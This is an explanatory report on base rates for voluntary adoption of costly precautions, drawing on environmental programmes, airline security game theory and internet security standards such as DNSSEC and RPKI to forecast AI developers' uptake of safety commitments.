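# How often costly precautions are adopted voluntarily, and what this implies for AI safeguards

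## What counts as a voluntary costly precaution, and how is its uptake measured?

A costly precaution is a protective measure, such as a filter on a factory chimney, that requires its adopter to give up money, time or performance while most of the benefit goes to other people. Because adopters receive only part of the benefit, they tend to use less of the measure than would be good for everyone.

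Lojack, a voluntary precaution that economists have measured, is a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so it makes stealing any car in the area riskier without making its owner's car less likely to be stolen than others. Auto theft in Boston fell by 50% after Lojack arrived, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*. Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more unit was as much as 15 times its cost, and drivers still bought too few.

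Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice about whether to test their systems for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and restrict who uses them. These precautions take staff and can delay a release, and many of the people they protect are not customers. One way to forecast how many companies will take them without a legal duty is to look at how often firms in other fields took comparable steps. Measured uptake in the same industry can be 10% or 80%, depending on what one counts.

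### The AI terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text, and most current models learn how to do so from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare, defines an AI developer as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). This includes a start-up that adjusts another company's model as well as the leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

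A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers keep them secret and sell access over the internet, which allows safeguards such as watching for misuse and closing accounts. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run out of the developer's sight.

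A safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its models for severe risks and limiting those risks. Most of these policies consist of conditional promises. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security and restrict use before going further. The signatories of the Seoul commitments of May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks.

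### Between voluntary and required

A precaution is voluntary when no law in force requires the actor to take it. A householder who salts an icy pavement does so voluntarily if the town has no rule about ice, but not if the council fines people for leaving it. Whether an act is voluntary can therefore depend on the place, the date and the person. Publishing a safety framework was voluntary everywhere in 2023, but California has since passed SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for such frameworks. A developer that publishes one because SB 53 requires it to is not doing so voluntarily.

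The definition is easy to apply, but it covers very different situations. Many firms volunteer under regulatory threat, the expectation that a law will follow if voluntary action fails. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, places negotiated agreements between government and industry closest to regulation, because officials expect the firms to comply and often threaten a law if they don't. Open challenges, which firms may accept or decline, involve less pressure. In a European Commission survey of businesses about voluntary environmental agreements, roughly two thirds named avoiding or postponing regulation as the most important benefit.

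Even an open challenge can come with the prospect of regulation. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% and later by 50%. Coglianese and Nash point out in *Motivating Without Mandates* (2016) that the agency had already announced plans to regulate most of those chemicals. Joining was voluntary, but the rate at which firms joined is weak evidence of what firms would do in an industry that expects no regulation.

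Private pressure also makes it harder to tell whether a precaution is voluntary. A gatekeeper requirement is a condition that a platform, customer, insurer or other private party sets for those who depend on it. No statute obliges a supplier to meet a large customer's security standard, but the supplier may lose most of its income if it declines. Private pressure also varies in strength. Insurers offered discounts for Lojack that Ayres and Levitt judged far too small, and a driver could ignore them at little cost. A driver has much less choice if an insurer refuses to cover a car without the device.

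Some voluntary documents help a firm obey a binding law. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes ways to meet them. Signing the code is optional, and Bengio and colleagues count more than two dozen companies that had done so by December 2025. The Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. A high signing rate is therefore some evidence of how firms prefer to comply, but only weak evidence of what they would do without the Act.

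### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable actors who adopted comparable precautions in the past. If 3 of the 20 households on a street salted the pavement last winter, the base rate for that street is 15%. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate the rate, which here is the 20 households.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains the use of base rates with the example of a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel. The publisher knows the book's author, style and plot, and also knows how novels in general have sold. People rely on the first kind of knowledge even when it tells them little, and neglect the second. Writers and scientists, for example, keep underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience of missing their own deadlines. For AI safeguards, a developer's mission statement and the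 sincerity of its staff are like the novel's plot, while the record of what other firms did after making similar statements is like other novels' sales.

Choosing the reference class takes judgement. The publisher could look at other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or all hard-cover novels. The widest class gives the most data, but its members may have little in common with the book in question, and the most similar class may hold only a few cases. Anyone forecasting the behaviour of AI developers has the same difficulty. There are decades of data on environmental programmes and internet security standards, but they come from firms unlike AI companies, and AI companies' own promises are recent and few.

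A forecaster should start with the base rate and then adjust the estimate for what is known about the particular case. Kahneman and Tversky argue that a prediction should fall between the class average and the forecaster's impression of the case. The more weakly such impressions have correlated with past outcomes, the closer the prediction should be to the average. If a publisher's impressions of manuscripts had always been unrelated to sales, the best forecast for every manuscript would be the average.

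### The five stages of adoption

Adoption of a precaution usually happens in stages. A firm pledges to take the precaution, publishes a policy, implements it, has someone outside the firm verify it, and keeps to it when it becomes costly. Suppose that an industry of 100 firms loses three in ten at every stage. Then 70 firms pledge, 49 publish a policy, 34 implement it, 24 obtain verification and 17 hold to it under pressure. One observer could truthfully report an uptake of 70% and another an uptake of 17%. (Real firms do not always go in order. Some take a precaution for years without announcing it, and a count of pledges misses them.)

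Sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House in 2023 and 2024, so uptake among them was 100% when measured by signing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched each company's public documents for evidence. The average company satisfied about 53% of the items. That score reflects disclosure as well as implementation, because a company that had done the work but published nothing about it scored zero on that item. Companies have a fair reason not to publish some details, such as how they protect their models' weights from theft.

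Outsiders often cannot tell whether firms have kept their voluntary commitments. Harrison reports a European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, which found that 118 did not require firms to report the results of their monitoring and 47 did not require monitoring at all. AI developers' promises have a similar weakness. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the leading developers have spent more on safety than any law required, but they also decide for themselves what safety means, whether they have met their own standards and when to revise their commitments. Competition adds pressure to weaken those commitments, because a developer that relaxes its standards gives its rivals a commercial reason to do the same.

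Other industries were slow to move beyond self-assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) traces much of today's compulsory outside checking to disasters. For example, US law began requiring medicines to be approved before sale only after a poisonous liquid preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception, because its industry leaders campaigned for the 1926 federal act that made some certification compulsory. They believed that aeroplanes could not fulfil their commercial promise unless the federal government raised safety standards. For most voluntary measures, then, there are likely to be plenty of figures for pledges and policies but few for the later stages.

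How much a stage demands also matters. To join 33/50, a firm only had to write to the EPA and promise a reduction of any size in any of the listed chemicals. Coglianese and Nash treat a programme's effect as the number of participants multiplied by the average change each one makes. An easy entry condition can raise the number of participants while lowering the average change.

### Count and coverage

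Suppose that in another industry of 100 firms, only the 10 largest adopt a precaution, and they hold 80% of the market. Uptake is then 10% by count and 80% by coverage, which is the share of activity or risk that adopters account for.

Only 13% of the firms that the EPA contacted joined the 33/50 programme, but they had produced about 58% of the pollution in 1990. This share is calculated from Harrison's figures. Between 1990 and 1995 the joiners cut their own releases by 55%, which amounted to 32% of all releases in 1990, and 32 divided by 55 is about 58%.

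Coverage is the better measure when harm grows with volume. Damage to a river depends on how much the factories along it discharge, not on how many there are, so it makes sense for an agency with limited staff to recruit the biggest polluters first. Count is the better measure for predicting what a single firm will do, particularly a small one. In the invented industry, none of the small firms adopted, so a forecaster who gave one of them an 80% chance of adopting would be badly wrong.

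Coverage can also mislead when a single non-adopter can cause the whole harm. Suppose each firm without the precaution has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and the precaution removes this chance. With no adopters, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If the 10 large firms adopt, coverage rises to 80%, but the chance of a disaster only falls to 1 − 0.99<sup>90</sup>, or about 60%.

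That result depends on the assumption that a small firm is as dangerous as a large one. If risk rose in proportion to market share instead, the same 10 adoptions would lower the yearly chance to about 18%. How well either assumption fits AI depends on what models from outside the leading labs can do. If only the most capable models could cause a catastrophe, a handful of adopters might cover nearly all of the risk. A sufficiently capable open-weight model would change that, however small its developer's market share, because anyone could download it.

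Both measures need a denominator, which differs between programmes. The 13% for 33/50 is a share of the firms the EPA contacted. Performance Track, a later EPA programme, rewarded facilities for going beyond their legal duties. At its peak in 2008 it had about 575 members, well under 1% of the hundreds of thousands of facilities that Coglianese and Nash count as potential members. If the agency had written to 2,000 promising candidates and reported the share that accepted, the same 575 members would have given a rate of 29%. Rates for AI developers depend just as much on whether the denominator includes every organisation that adapts a model or only the few that train the largest ones.

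### Missing programmes and self-selected members

Published uptake rates come from programmes that got far enough to have members, because a proposal that collapses for lack of interest rarely produces a figure. If organisers attempt ten programmes, six never start and the other four average 30% uptake, the published average will be 30%, while the average over all ten will be 12%. For example, the EPA tried to continue the 33/50 programme with stricter entry conditions, but the attempt failed, as Coglianese and Nash recount. Past rates therefore probably overstate the uptake that a newly proposed precaution will achieve, especially a demanding one.

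Firms that join a programme also differ from those that stay out before the programme has any effect. Members of environmental programmes tend to be larger, release more toxic material and face more regulation, so comparing them with non-members mixes the programme's effect with the effects of these differences. Firms that joined 33/50 cut their releases by 55%, while firms that stayed out cut theirs by 36%. The difference comes to 11% of all releases in 1990, and Harrison regards even this as an upper limit, because firms already planning large cuts had a strong incentive to join for the credit. Selection can also make a scheme look less effective than it was. Some analysts of the energy-saving schemes of the 1970s argued that subsidies attracted people who would otherwise have done less than their neighbours.

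Early joiners are a poor basis for forecasting uptake among companies that have yet to decide. The seven companies that first signed the White House commitments, in July 2023, averaged 69% on Wang and colleagues' scale, while the eight that signed that September averaged about 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the way the first group worked. Similarly, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2007), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found that firms that entered environmental agreements at the start were more likely to make real changes, while late joiners were more likely to cooperate in name only. Any numerical estimate for smaller AI developers has to allow for this difference, because most of the evidence on AI safeguards comes from companies that volunteered early.

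## Why would anyone adopt a costly precaution unprompted, and when do others follow?

A firm that cares only about its own finances will adopt a precaution if the losses it avoids, plus any reward for adopting, exceed the cost. Suppose a chemical plant has a 2% chance each year of a leak that would cost the plant $1 million and its neighbours $9 million. A valve that prevents the leak costs $50,000 a year. The plant's expected loss is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000 a year, so it saves $30,000 a year by doing without the valve. If the neighbours' losses are included, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, four times the cost of the valve. But the plant doesn't count those losses, so it would make the same decision even if a leak cost the neighbours $900 million.

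If the plant had to compensate its neighbours in full, it would face the whole $200,000 and buy the valve. A reward would also work, such as an insurance discount of more than $30,000 a year. Liability is limited in practice, though, because victims have to prove who caused the harm, which can be slow and expensive, and a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does little to prevent disasters that would cost many times what the firm is worth.

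### When one actor's safety depends on another's

The plant could remove its own risk by buying a valve, but many actors can't fully protect themselves. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this problem using the example of airlines that screen luggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta. The bag changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

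The basic model has two identical airlines. Each decides whether to pay a cost, c, to screen its own passengers' bags. An airline that doesn't screen has a probability p of suffering a loss, L, from a bomb in one of those bags. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a probability q that a bomb in a bag transferred from it causes the same loss. Screening removes only the first risk, because there is no time to check transferred bags. A second bomb would not increase the loss.

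Suppose that L is 100, p is 0.2, q is 0.3 and screening costs 17. (Real probabilities are far smaller, but these make the arithmetic easy.) An airline's expected costs are then:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **This airline screens** | 17 | 17 + 30 = 47 |
| **This airline does not screen** | 20 | 20 + 24 = 44 |

The 24 is 80% of 30, because a transferred bomb only adds to the loss if the airline's own passengers haven't already caused it.

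Screening saves an airline 3 if the other airline screens and loses it 3 if the other doesn't. An airline gains by screening if the cost is below pL, or 20, when the other screens, and below pL(1 − q), or 14, when the other doesn't. The limit is lower in the second case because there is a 30% chance that a transferred bag would destroy the plane anyway. At a cost of 17, it is therefore stable for both airlines to screen or for neither to, since neither gains by changing its decision alone. They could remain unprotected indefinitely, each expecting to lose 44, when each would pay only 17 if both screened.

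If screening costs between 14 and 20, each airline will screen as long as it is confident that the other will. If it costs between 20 and 44, each airline would save money by not screening, whatever the other did, even though both would be better off if both screened. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and getting both airlines to screen takes a penalty, a subsidy or some other outside pressure. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could apply that pressure by having its members refuse bags from airlines that don't screen.

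Differences between actors can also start adoption. An airline that can screen for 12 will do so whatever the other airline does, and the airline with a cost of 17 will then follow. *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther's later and more general version of the model, describes the smallest group whose adoption would lead everyone else to adopt, and shows that this group is also the cheapest to persuade.

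Larger groups can be much harder to protect. A bomb explodes once, but a computer virus can spread from one machine to all the others. On a network of n computers where no other machine is protected, an owner gains by protecting one only if it costs less than pL(1 − q)<sup>n−1</sup>. If L is 100, p is 0.2 and q is 0.1, that limit is 18 for two computers, about 7.7 for ten and about 0.1 for fifty.

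Other people's precautions can either strengthen or weaken the case for taking one's own. Someone whose neighbours have all had a flu vaccine has less reason to get one, so uptake tends to settle somewhere between nobody and everybody. A visible burglar alarm has the opposite effect. If a thief who would have picked one of ten houses at random avoids the one with an alarm, the chance of a burglary at each of the others rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9, which gives their owners more reason to buy alarms too.

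An AI developer would be in the airlines' position if a rival's model could cause a disaster that ruined both companies, for instance by turning the public against the whole industry. The developer's own safeguards would then be worth less to it if the rival had none. This would help explain why a developer might support an industry-wide safeguard but decline to adopt it alone.

### How adoption spreads or stalls

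Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines an actor's threshold as the number of others who must act before the actor finds it worthwhile to join them. If ten firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the firm with threshold 0 adopts a precaution without waiting for anyone. The firm with threshold 1 then follows. That makes two adopters, which is enough for the firm with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have adopted.

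Now suppose the firm with threshold 1 instead waits for two adopters. The firm with threshold 0 still adopts, but nobody follows, because each of the other nine is waiting for at least two. Uptake falls from 100% to 10%, although the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

Granovetter's own example was a crowd of 100 people, each of whom would join a riot once a certain number of others, their threshold, were rioting. If the crowd had exactly one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, everyone would riot. But if crowds of 100 formed at random in a city where those thresholds were equally common, chance gaps would leave about half of the crowds with either no rioters or only one. Granovetter warned against inferring people's attitudes from what a crowd does, since two almost identical crowds can behave in opposite ways.

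This complicates the use of base rates. A precaution that only 10% of firms adopted may have narrowly missed reaching 100%, so low uptake in one industry does not prove that its firms were unwilling. An average over many industries is safer to use than a single case, but the forecast for any one industry should still have a wide range.

Actors also give some people's choices more weight than others'. Granovetter considered a person who will join in once half of a 100-person crowd has. So far 48 have joined, including 15 of the person's 20 friends. If each friend counts twice as much as a stranger, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. Similarly, a small AI developer may care more about what its closest competitors do than about the industry average.

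Thresholds can be high because a precaution is worth little until many people use it. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) gives the example of signed email. Bob, whose software can check signatures, receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. If everyone signed their email, Bob could treat the message as a forgery. If few people do, Alice may have sent it without a signature. Bob can accept unsigned messages, in which case signatures hardly protect him, or reject them and lose touch with most of the people he knows. Early adopters bear the full burden of switching for little benefit, so everyone may wait, even if all would gain from switching together.

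Ozment and Schechter describe several ways to get past this point. A government can subsidise early adopters or require some users to adopt, and a group can agree to switch at the same time. A gatekeeper can also require adoption, as credit card companies did when they made online merchants use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. Designers can also make the technology useful inside a single organisation. SSH, a secure way to control a computer remotely, spread easily because an organisation got nearly all the benefit by switching its own machines, and the new commands worked much like the old ones.

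A precaution that succeeds inside organisations doesn't always spread beyond them. IPsec, a standard for encrypting and authenticating internet traffic, became common in companies' private networks. Outsiders gained nothing from that use, so it gave them no reason to adopt IPsec.

Some AI safeguards, like signed email, are less useful when few others adopt them. A missing label on a picture is poor evidence that a person made it unless nearly all image generators label their output. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, by contrast, is just as informative if no other developer does it. Developers may still wait for each other before testing, but their reason would be cost or competition.

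### Adopting to prevent or soften a law

A firm may also adopt a precaution because of the threat of a law. If a law would cost a firm $10 million and has a 40% chance of passing, the firm should be willing to spend up to $4 million on voluntary action that would remove that chance. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models the negotiation between a regulator and a polluter facing such a threat. In the model, the two can always reach an agreement that benefits both, and the firm generally cuts more pollution when the law is more likely, so voluntary effort should shrink if the threat fades.

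Agreement is harder when a law would apply to a whole industry, because a firm can benefit from its rivals' efforts without making any of its own. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The government wants total emissions of 16 units and will tax both firms if they don't reach that target voluntarily. If the firms share the cut equally, each earns $96. If only one cuts, it earns $84 and the other still earns $100. If neither cuts, the tax leaves each with $64.

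Each firm would prefer the other to do all the work. But a firm whose rival refuses is better off acting alone, with $84 rather than $64. In the stable result, one firm takes part and the other doesn't. In the full model, with any number of firms, some usually join and meet the target while the rest contribute nothing. Uptake of 50% can therefore be enough to prevent a law, and the remaining firms then have no reason to join.

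A stricter target makes cooperation more fragile. If the government wants total emissions of 12 units, a firm that acts alone earns $36, the same as it would earn under the tax, so it is also stable for neither firm to act. The firms in this example are identical, so it doesn't show which of them will contribute. But Dawson and Segerson cite a European Environment Agency survey which found that small and medium-sized firms often contributed nothing to agreements that a trade association had negotiated. That is a reason to expect lower uptake among small AI developers than among the leading labs.

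*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models when the public would press for a law. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for stricter rules. If organising is very expensive, consumers pose no threat and firms do nothing. If it is very cheap, firms may not try to prevent lobbying, because they would have to cut so much. Voluntary cuts to prevent a law make sense only when the cost of organising is between these extremes.

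They also compared releases of 17 toxic chemicals across US states from 1987 to 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases, as the theory implies if membership reflects the threat of regulation. The researchers used a statistical method to allow for the possibility that pollution itself makes people join. The comparison supports the theory, but membership may also reflect customers and employees who care about pollution, and firms might respond to them even if no law were likely.

 

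Voluntary action seems able to reduce the demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials on private regulation, meaning firms' voluntary efforts to restrain their own behaviour. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Firms that want to avoid a law therefore have a reason to recruit their rivals and to keep the programme undemanding enough for those rivals to accept.

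### Codes as clubs

Firms can also gain from a precaution if customers, investors or regulators reward it, but outsiders often can't tell which firms are careful. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats voluntary environmental codes, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care, as clubs that address this problem. Members meet a standard and in return may use the club's name. Only members get the reputational benefit, and one member's use of the name doesn't reduce the benefit to the others.

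A strict standard makes a voluntary program's name more valuable but membership more expensive, so fewer firms are likely to join. More members make the name better known, but if every firm belongs, membership no longer identifies the careful ones. One solution is to offer several levels, as the LEED scheme for buildings does with its ratings from Certified to Platinum.

Some firms will join a voluntary programme for the reputation and ignore its standard. Potoski and Prakash list three defences against this: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. They add that small firms sometimes join because a customer insists, then fall short for lack of staff or expertise. Training might help such a firm, but sanctions would do little.

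Nash found that the government programmes offering the most significant regulatory benefits tend to have the fewest members, and traced this to how the programmes are designed. An agency that offers relief from a rule is likely to demand more in return. Club theory suggests that AI developers' uptake of safety commitments will depend on whether buyers value them and can tell serious ones from empty ones.

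### Promises in an AI race

Competition also discourages precautions, because a careful developer may lose to a faster one. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing to build an AI system and win a large prize. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

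Suppose two teams compete for a prize worth 100, and skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast but brings a 50% chance of disaster. Ignoring the smaller sums in the model, two careful teams get 50 each. Two careless teams expect 37.5 each, which is 50, times 1.5 for winning sooner, times 0.5 for the chance of avoiding disaster. If only one team is careless, it expects 75 and the careful team gets nothing. Each team therefore does better by being careless, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both were careful.

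At this speed advantage, the teams' individual and shared interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, two careless teams earn more than two careful ones. Above it, careful behaviour spreads without help, because the model's teams tend to copy whoever earns more.

Han and colleagues then let teams in their model promise each other to be careful. A promise takes effect only if both teams make it, and a team that declines can be careless without punishment. If a team promises and then cheats, either the other team or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. When the other team does this, it also sets itself back. Some teams keep their promises, some cheat, some refuse to promise and some punish cheats.

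Promises backed by punishment led to good outcomes for the teams at every level of risk. Punishing all carelessness did worse in some conditions, because it also discouraged risks that were worth taking. To avoid that mistake, regulators would need to know how dangerous a technology is, and they often don't know this early in its development.

These results depend on two assumptions that fit AI poorly. In the model, a disaster hurts only the careless team, so a risk can count as worth taking even if it would be terrible for the public. The teams can also see when a partner has cheated, but outsiders often can't tell whether an AI developer has kept its commitments.

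The model includes punishment, so it is not evidence that promises work without enforcement. But its payoffs indicate when an unenforced promise could hold. With a 50% chance of disaster, a team that cheats a careful partner expects 75 instead of 50, so the promise is worth little. Cheating is the worse choice only when the chance of disaster exceeds about 67%. If cheating made a team only slightly faster, the chance would still have to exceed 50%, because the faster team takes the whole prize. Few developers are likely to think that skipping a precaution is that dangerous to themselves. Unenforced promises are more useful in cases like the airlines with a screening cost of 17, where each side wants to take the precaution once it trusts the other to do so.

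### Who should adopt, according to each theory

The theories differ on which firms will adopt and on how those firms affect the rest:

| Theory | Likely adopters | Effect on firms that have not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Private calculation | Firms with low costs or large losses of their own | None |
| Interdependent security | Firms with low costs, then firms that their risks could reach | Usually a stronger incentive, but a weaker one in cases like vaccination |
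| Thresholds | Firms willing to go first, then firms that watch them closely | A stronger incentive |
| Regulatory threat | Firms that a law would hurt and whose absence could make the voluntary effort fail | A weaker incentive once enough firms have joined |
| Clubs | Firms whose customers or investors reward a good name | A stronger incentive at first, then a weaker one as membership stops standing out |
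| Promises in a race | Firms whose rivals also promise and can detect and punish cheating | A stronger incentive if enforcement works |

The theories' predictions differ most for the last firms to decide. If thresholds drive adoption, a small AI developer should become more likely to adopt a safeguard as more of its competitors adopt it. If the threat of regulation drives adoption, the same developer can go without the safeguard once the leading labs have done enough to satisfy legislators. Under club theory, its decision depends on whether its customers ask for the safeguard.

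A change in the threat of regulation would help tell these explanations apart. If a bill fails and firms soon abandon their precautions, they probably adopted them to prevent a law. Firms that adopted them to satisfy customers or avoid their own losses would have little reason to stop.

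## How often are opt-in security standards adopted?

Internet security standards are a good source of base rates because outsiders can measure their uptake. A researcher can send test traffic to thousands of networks and record which ones block it, regardless of what their operators have promised. Some standards mainly protect the adopter and others mainly protect strangers, so comparing their uptake can help test whether self-interest drives adoption.

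### Signing and checking domain names

When someone types example.org into a browser, a computer called a resolver looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). Internet providers run many of these resolvers. The original DNS had no way to detect a forged answer, so an attacker could send visitors to a fake site. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions, lets a domain's owner sign its records. The organisation that runs .org vouches for the owner's key, and a resolver can check the whole chain of signatures.

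Signing takes staff time, and a mistake can make the owner's site unreachable. Visitors get most of the protection, though the owner also benefits if fewer of them land on a forged site. A provider decides separately whether to check signatures on behalf of its customers. Neither step protects anyone without the other, a problem Ozment and Schechter described for signed email.

Early uptake of DNSSEC was tiny. Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues scanned about 147 million domains under .com, .net and .org every day for 21 months for *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem*. At the end of 2016, 0.6% of .com domains and 1.0% of .org domains had published a DNSSEC key. These figures overstated the protection, because 31% of the domains with DNSSEC lacked some of the records a resolver needs to validate them. Large hosting companies were responsible for most of the gaps.

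The same study found that 82% of resolvers requested signatures, but only 12% of those, or about 10% of all resolvers, checked them.

By 2025, about 20 years after DNSSEC was introduced, 7% of domains had a complete chain of signatures and the rate of checking had reached 36%, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). APNIC allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.

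The two percentages have different denominators. APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) defines the checking rate as the share of users whose resolvers check signatures, so one large provider can change it substantially. Comcast, one of the largest US providers, was checking signatures for all its customers by January 2012. A speaker at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2026) said that a coordinated project in Ghana raised the rate from 24% to 99%. CircleID, a site for internet industry news, points out that the 7% is the better guide to domain operators' own choices.

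Few DNS lookups go to a signed domain and also have the signature checked. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), using data from the network company Cloudflare, reports that 9.9% of DNS queries from July to September went to signed domains. Only 0.57% of queries had their signatures checked from end to end.

Uptake also varies widely between parts of the DNS. At the end of 2016, about 88% of the .gov domains measured were signed, compared with 45% of Dutch (.nl) domains and 0.5% of .com domains, according to the Internet Society's *State of DNSSEC Deployment 2016* (2016). The Dutch figure later reached about 60%, helped by financial incentives. CircleID (2023) reports rates above 50% for the Czech, Norwegian and Swedish domains. The number of signed .com domains rose from 1.5 million in 2020 to 7 million in 2023, about 4% of all .com domains.

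The technology and its benefits are much the same in each case, so the differences in adoption must come mostly from the companies and registries that manage domains. Much of the early growth Chung and colleagues observed came in jumps, each caused by a single hosting company switching DNSSEC on. One company did so for 11,026 .org domains in about two weeks.

To set up DNSSEC, domain owners often have to complete several manual steps with more than one company. A mistake can make the site unreachable until resolvers discard the faulty record. APNIC notes that several country domains, including the Swiss and Swedish ones, have successfully automated the process. But .com, which holds 42% of the world's domains, cannot do the same without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates the DNS.

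### Publishing and enforcing route records

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which announce to each other the addresses they can deliver traffic to. The system that carries these announcements has no built-in way to check them, so a network's operator can claim someone else's addresses, by mistake or to steal traffic.

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a standard from 2012, deals with this in two steps. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record, called a Route Origin Authorization, that names the network entitled to announce the block. Other networks then compare announcements with these records and drop any that conflict. Publishing a record protects the holder's addresses if other networks enforce it. Enforcing the records takes a network time and may block legitimate traffic, while much of the benefit goes to the address holders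 and to people trying to reach those addresses.

Most internet routes now have a valid published record. In February 2026, 60.3% of routes under IPv4, the older and still dominant form of internet address, matched a valid record, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). An automated count sent to RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list on 20 June 2026 found valid records for 705,032 of 1,058,575 routes, or 66.6%.

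A few organisations can change the figure quickly. According to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*, China's national internet registry began publishing records for the country's main providers in April 2026. By July, coverage of Chinese routes had risen from 4% to 81%. The rise is weak evidence of how willing each provider was, because the registry acted for many of them at once.

Counting organisations gives a lower rate than counting routes. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025), in *ru-RPKI-ready*, found that 49.3% of organisations with directly allocated addresses had published at least one record by early 2025, 13 years after the standard appeared. Yet they judged that 47% of the uncovered IPv4 routes would take minimal technical effort to cover. They also noted that some cloud providers require the records from customers, which makes part of this uptake less than voluntary.

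Far fewer networks enforce the records. *SoK* (2024), a review of RPKI research, cites a 2023 measurement in which 12.3% of networks had full protection. But a network can have this protection without enforcing the records itself, if its internet provider drops the bad announcements first.

*RoVista+* (Chung 2026) separated the two cases with an experiment. The researchers announced a block of their own addresses and published a correct record for it. They then showed a conflicting record to one of the servers that networks fetch records from. If a network that used this server lost contact with the test addresses, it was enforcing the records or sat behind another network that was. When several networks lost contact at exactly the same moment, the cause was probably a shared provider. For example, 94 networks behind Comcast lost contact together.

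Of the 21,827 networks in the study, 2,942 (13%) had protection and 1,127 (5%) enforced the records themselves. Those that enforced them were disproportionately large providers, which also protect the smaller networks behind them, so coverage is much higher than 5%. Kentik found that announcements that conflict with a record rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

APNIC reports a higher enforcement rate of 26.6%, but this is a share of measurement points rather than of networks. Regional rates range from 13.2% for the Asia-Pacific to 61.3% for the region that includes the United States. Enforcement is well behind publication by either measure.

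Operators usually publish RPKI records first because publishing carries little risk and the tools are mature. They put off enforcement for fear of dropping legitimate traffic. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) explains that networks which enforce the records do block legitimate announcements when a record contains an error. Publishing isn't entirely safe either, since a faulty record caused a national internet outage in North Korea.

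ASPA, a newer standard, shows what uptake can look like in the first year or two. It lets a network list its upstream providers so that others can spot announcements that took an implausible path. European networks gained easy access to it in 2025. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reports that about 0.5% of networks had published a list by February 2026, and Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* reports 2.54% for late July. Growth has been fast, but a low rate soon after launch is normal and is weak evidence of how widely a standard will eventually be adopted.

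### A voluntary code for network operators

Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) is an industry code that began in 2014. Internet providers that join must register their routes, keep their contact details current and help stop false route announcements from spreading. Members bear the cost of these measures, which benefit the whole internet.

Participation grew from 13 operators at the start to more than 1,300 organisations in June 2026, according to MANRS (2026), although monthly growth has flattened. The mailing-list count for the same month was 78,756 networks, which gives a participation rate of about 2%. This is only a rough estimate, because some participants run several networks and others, such as equipment makers, may run none.

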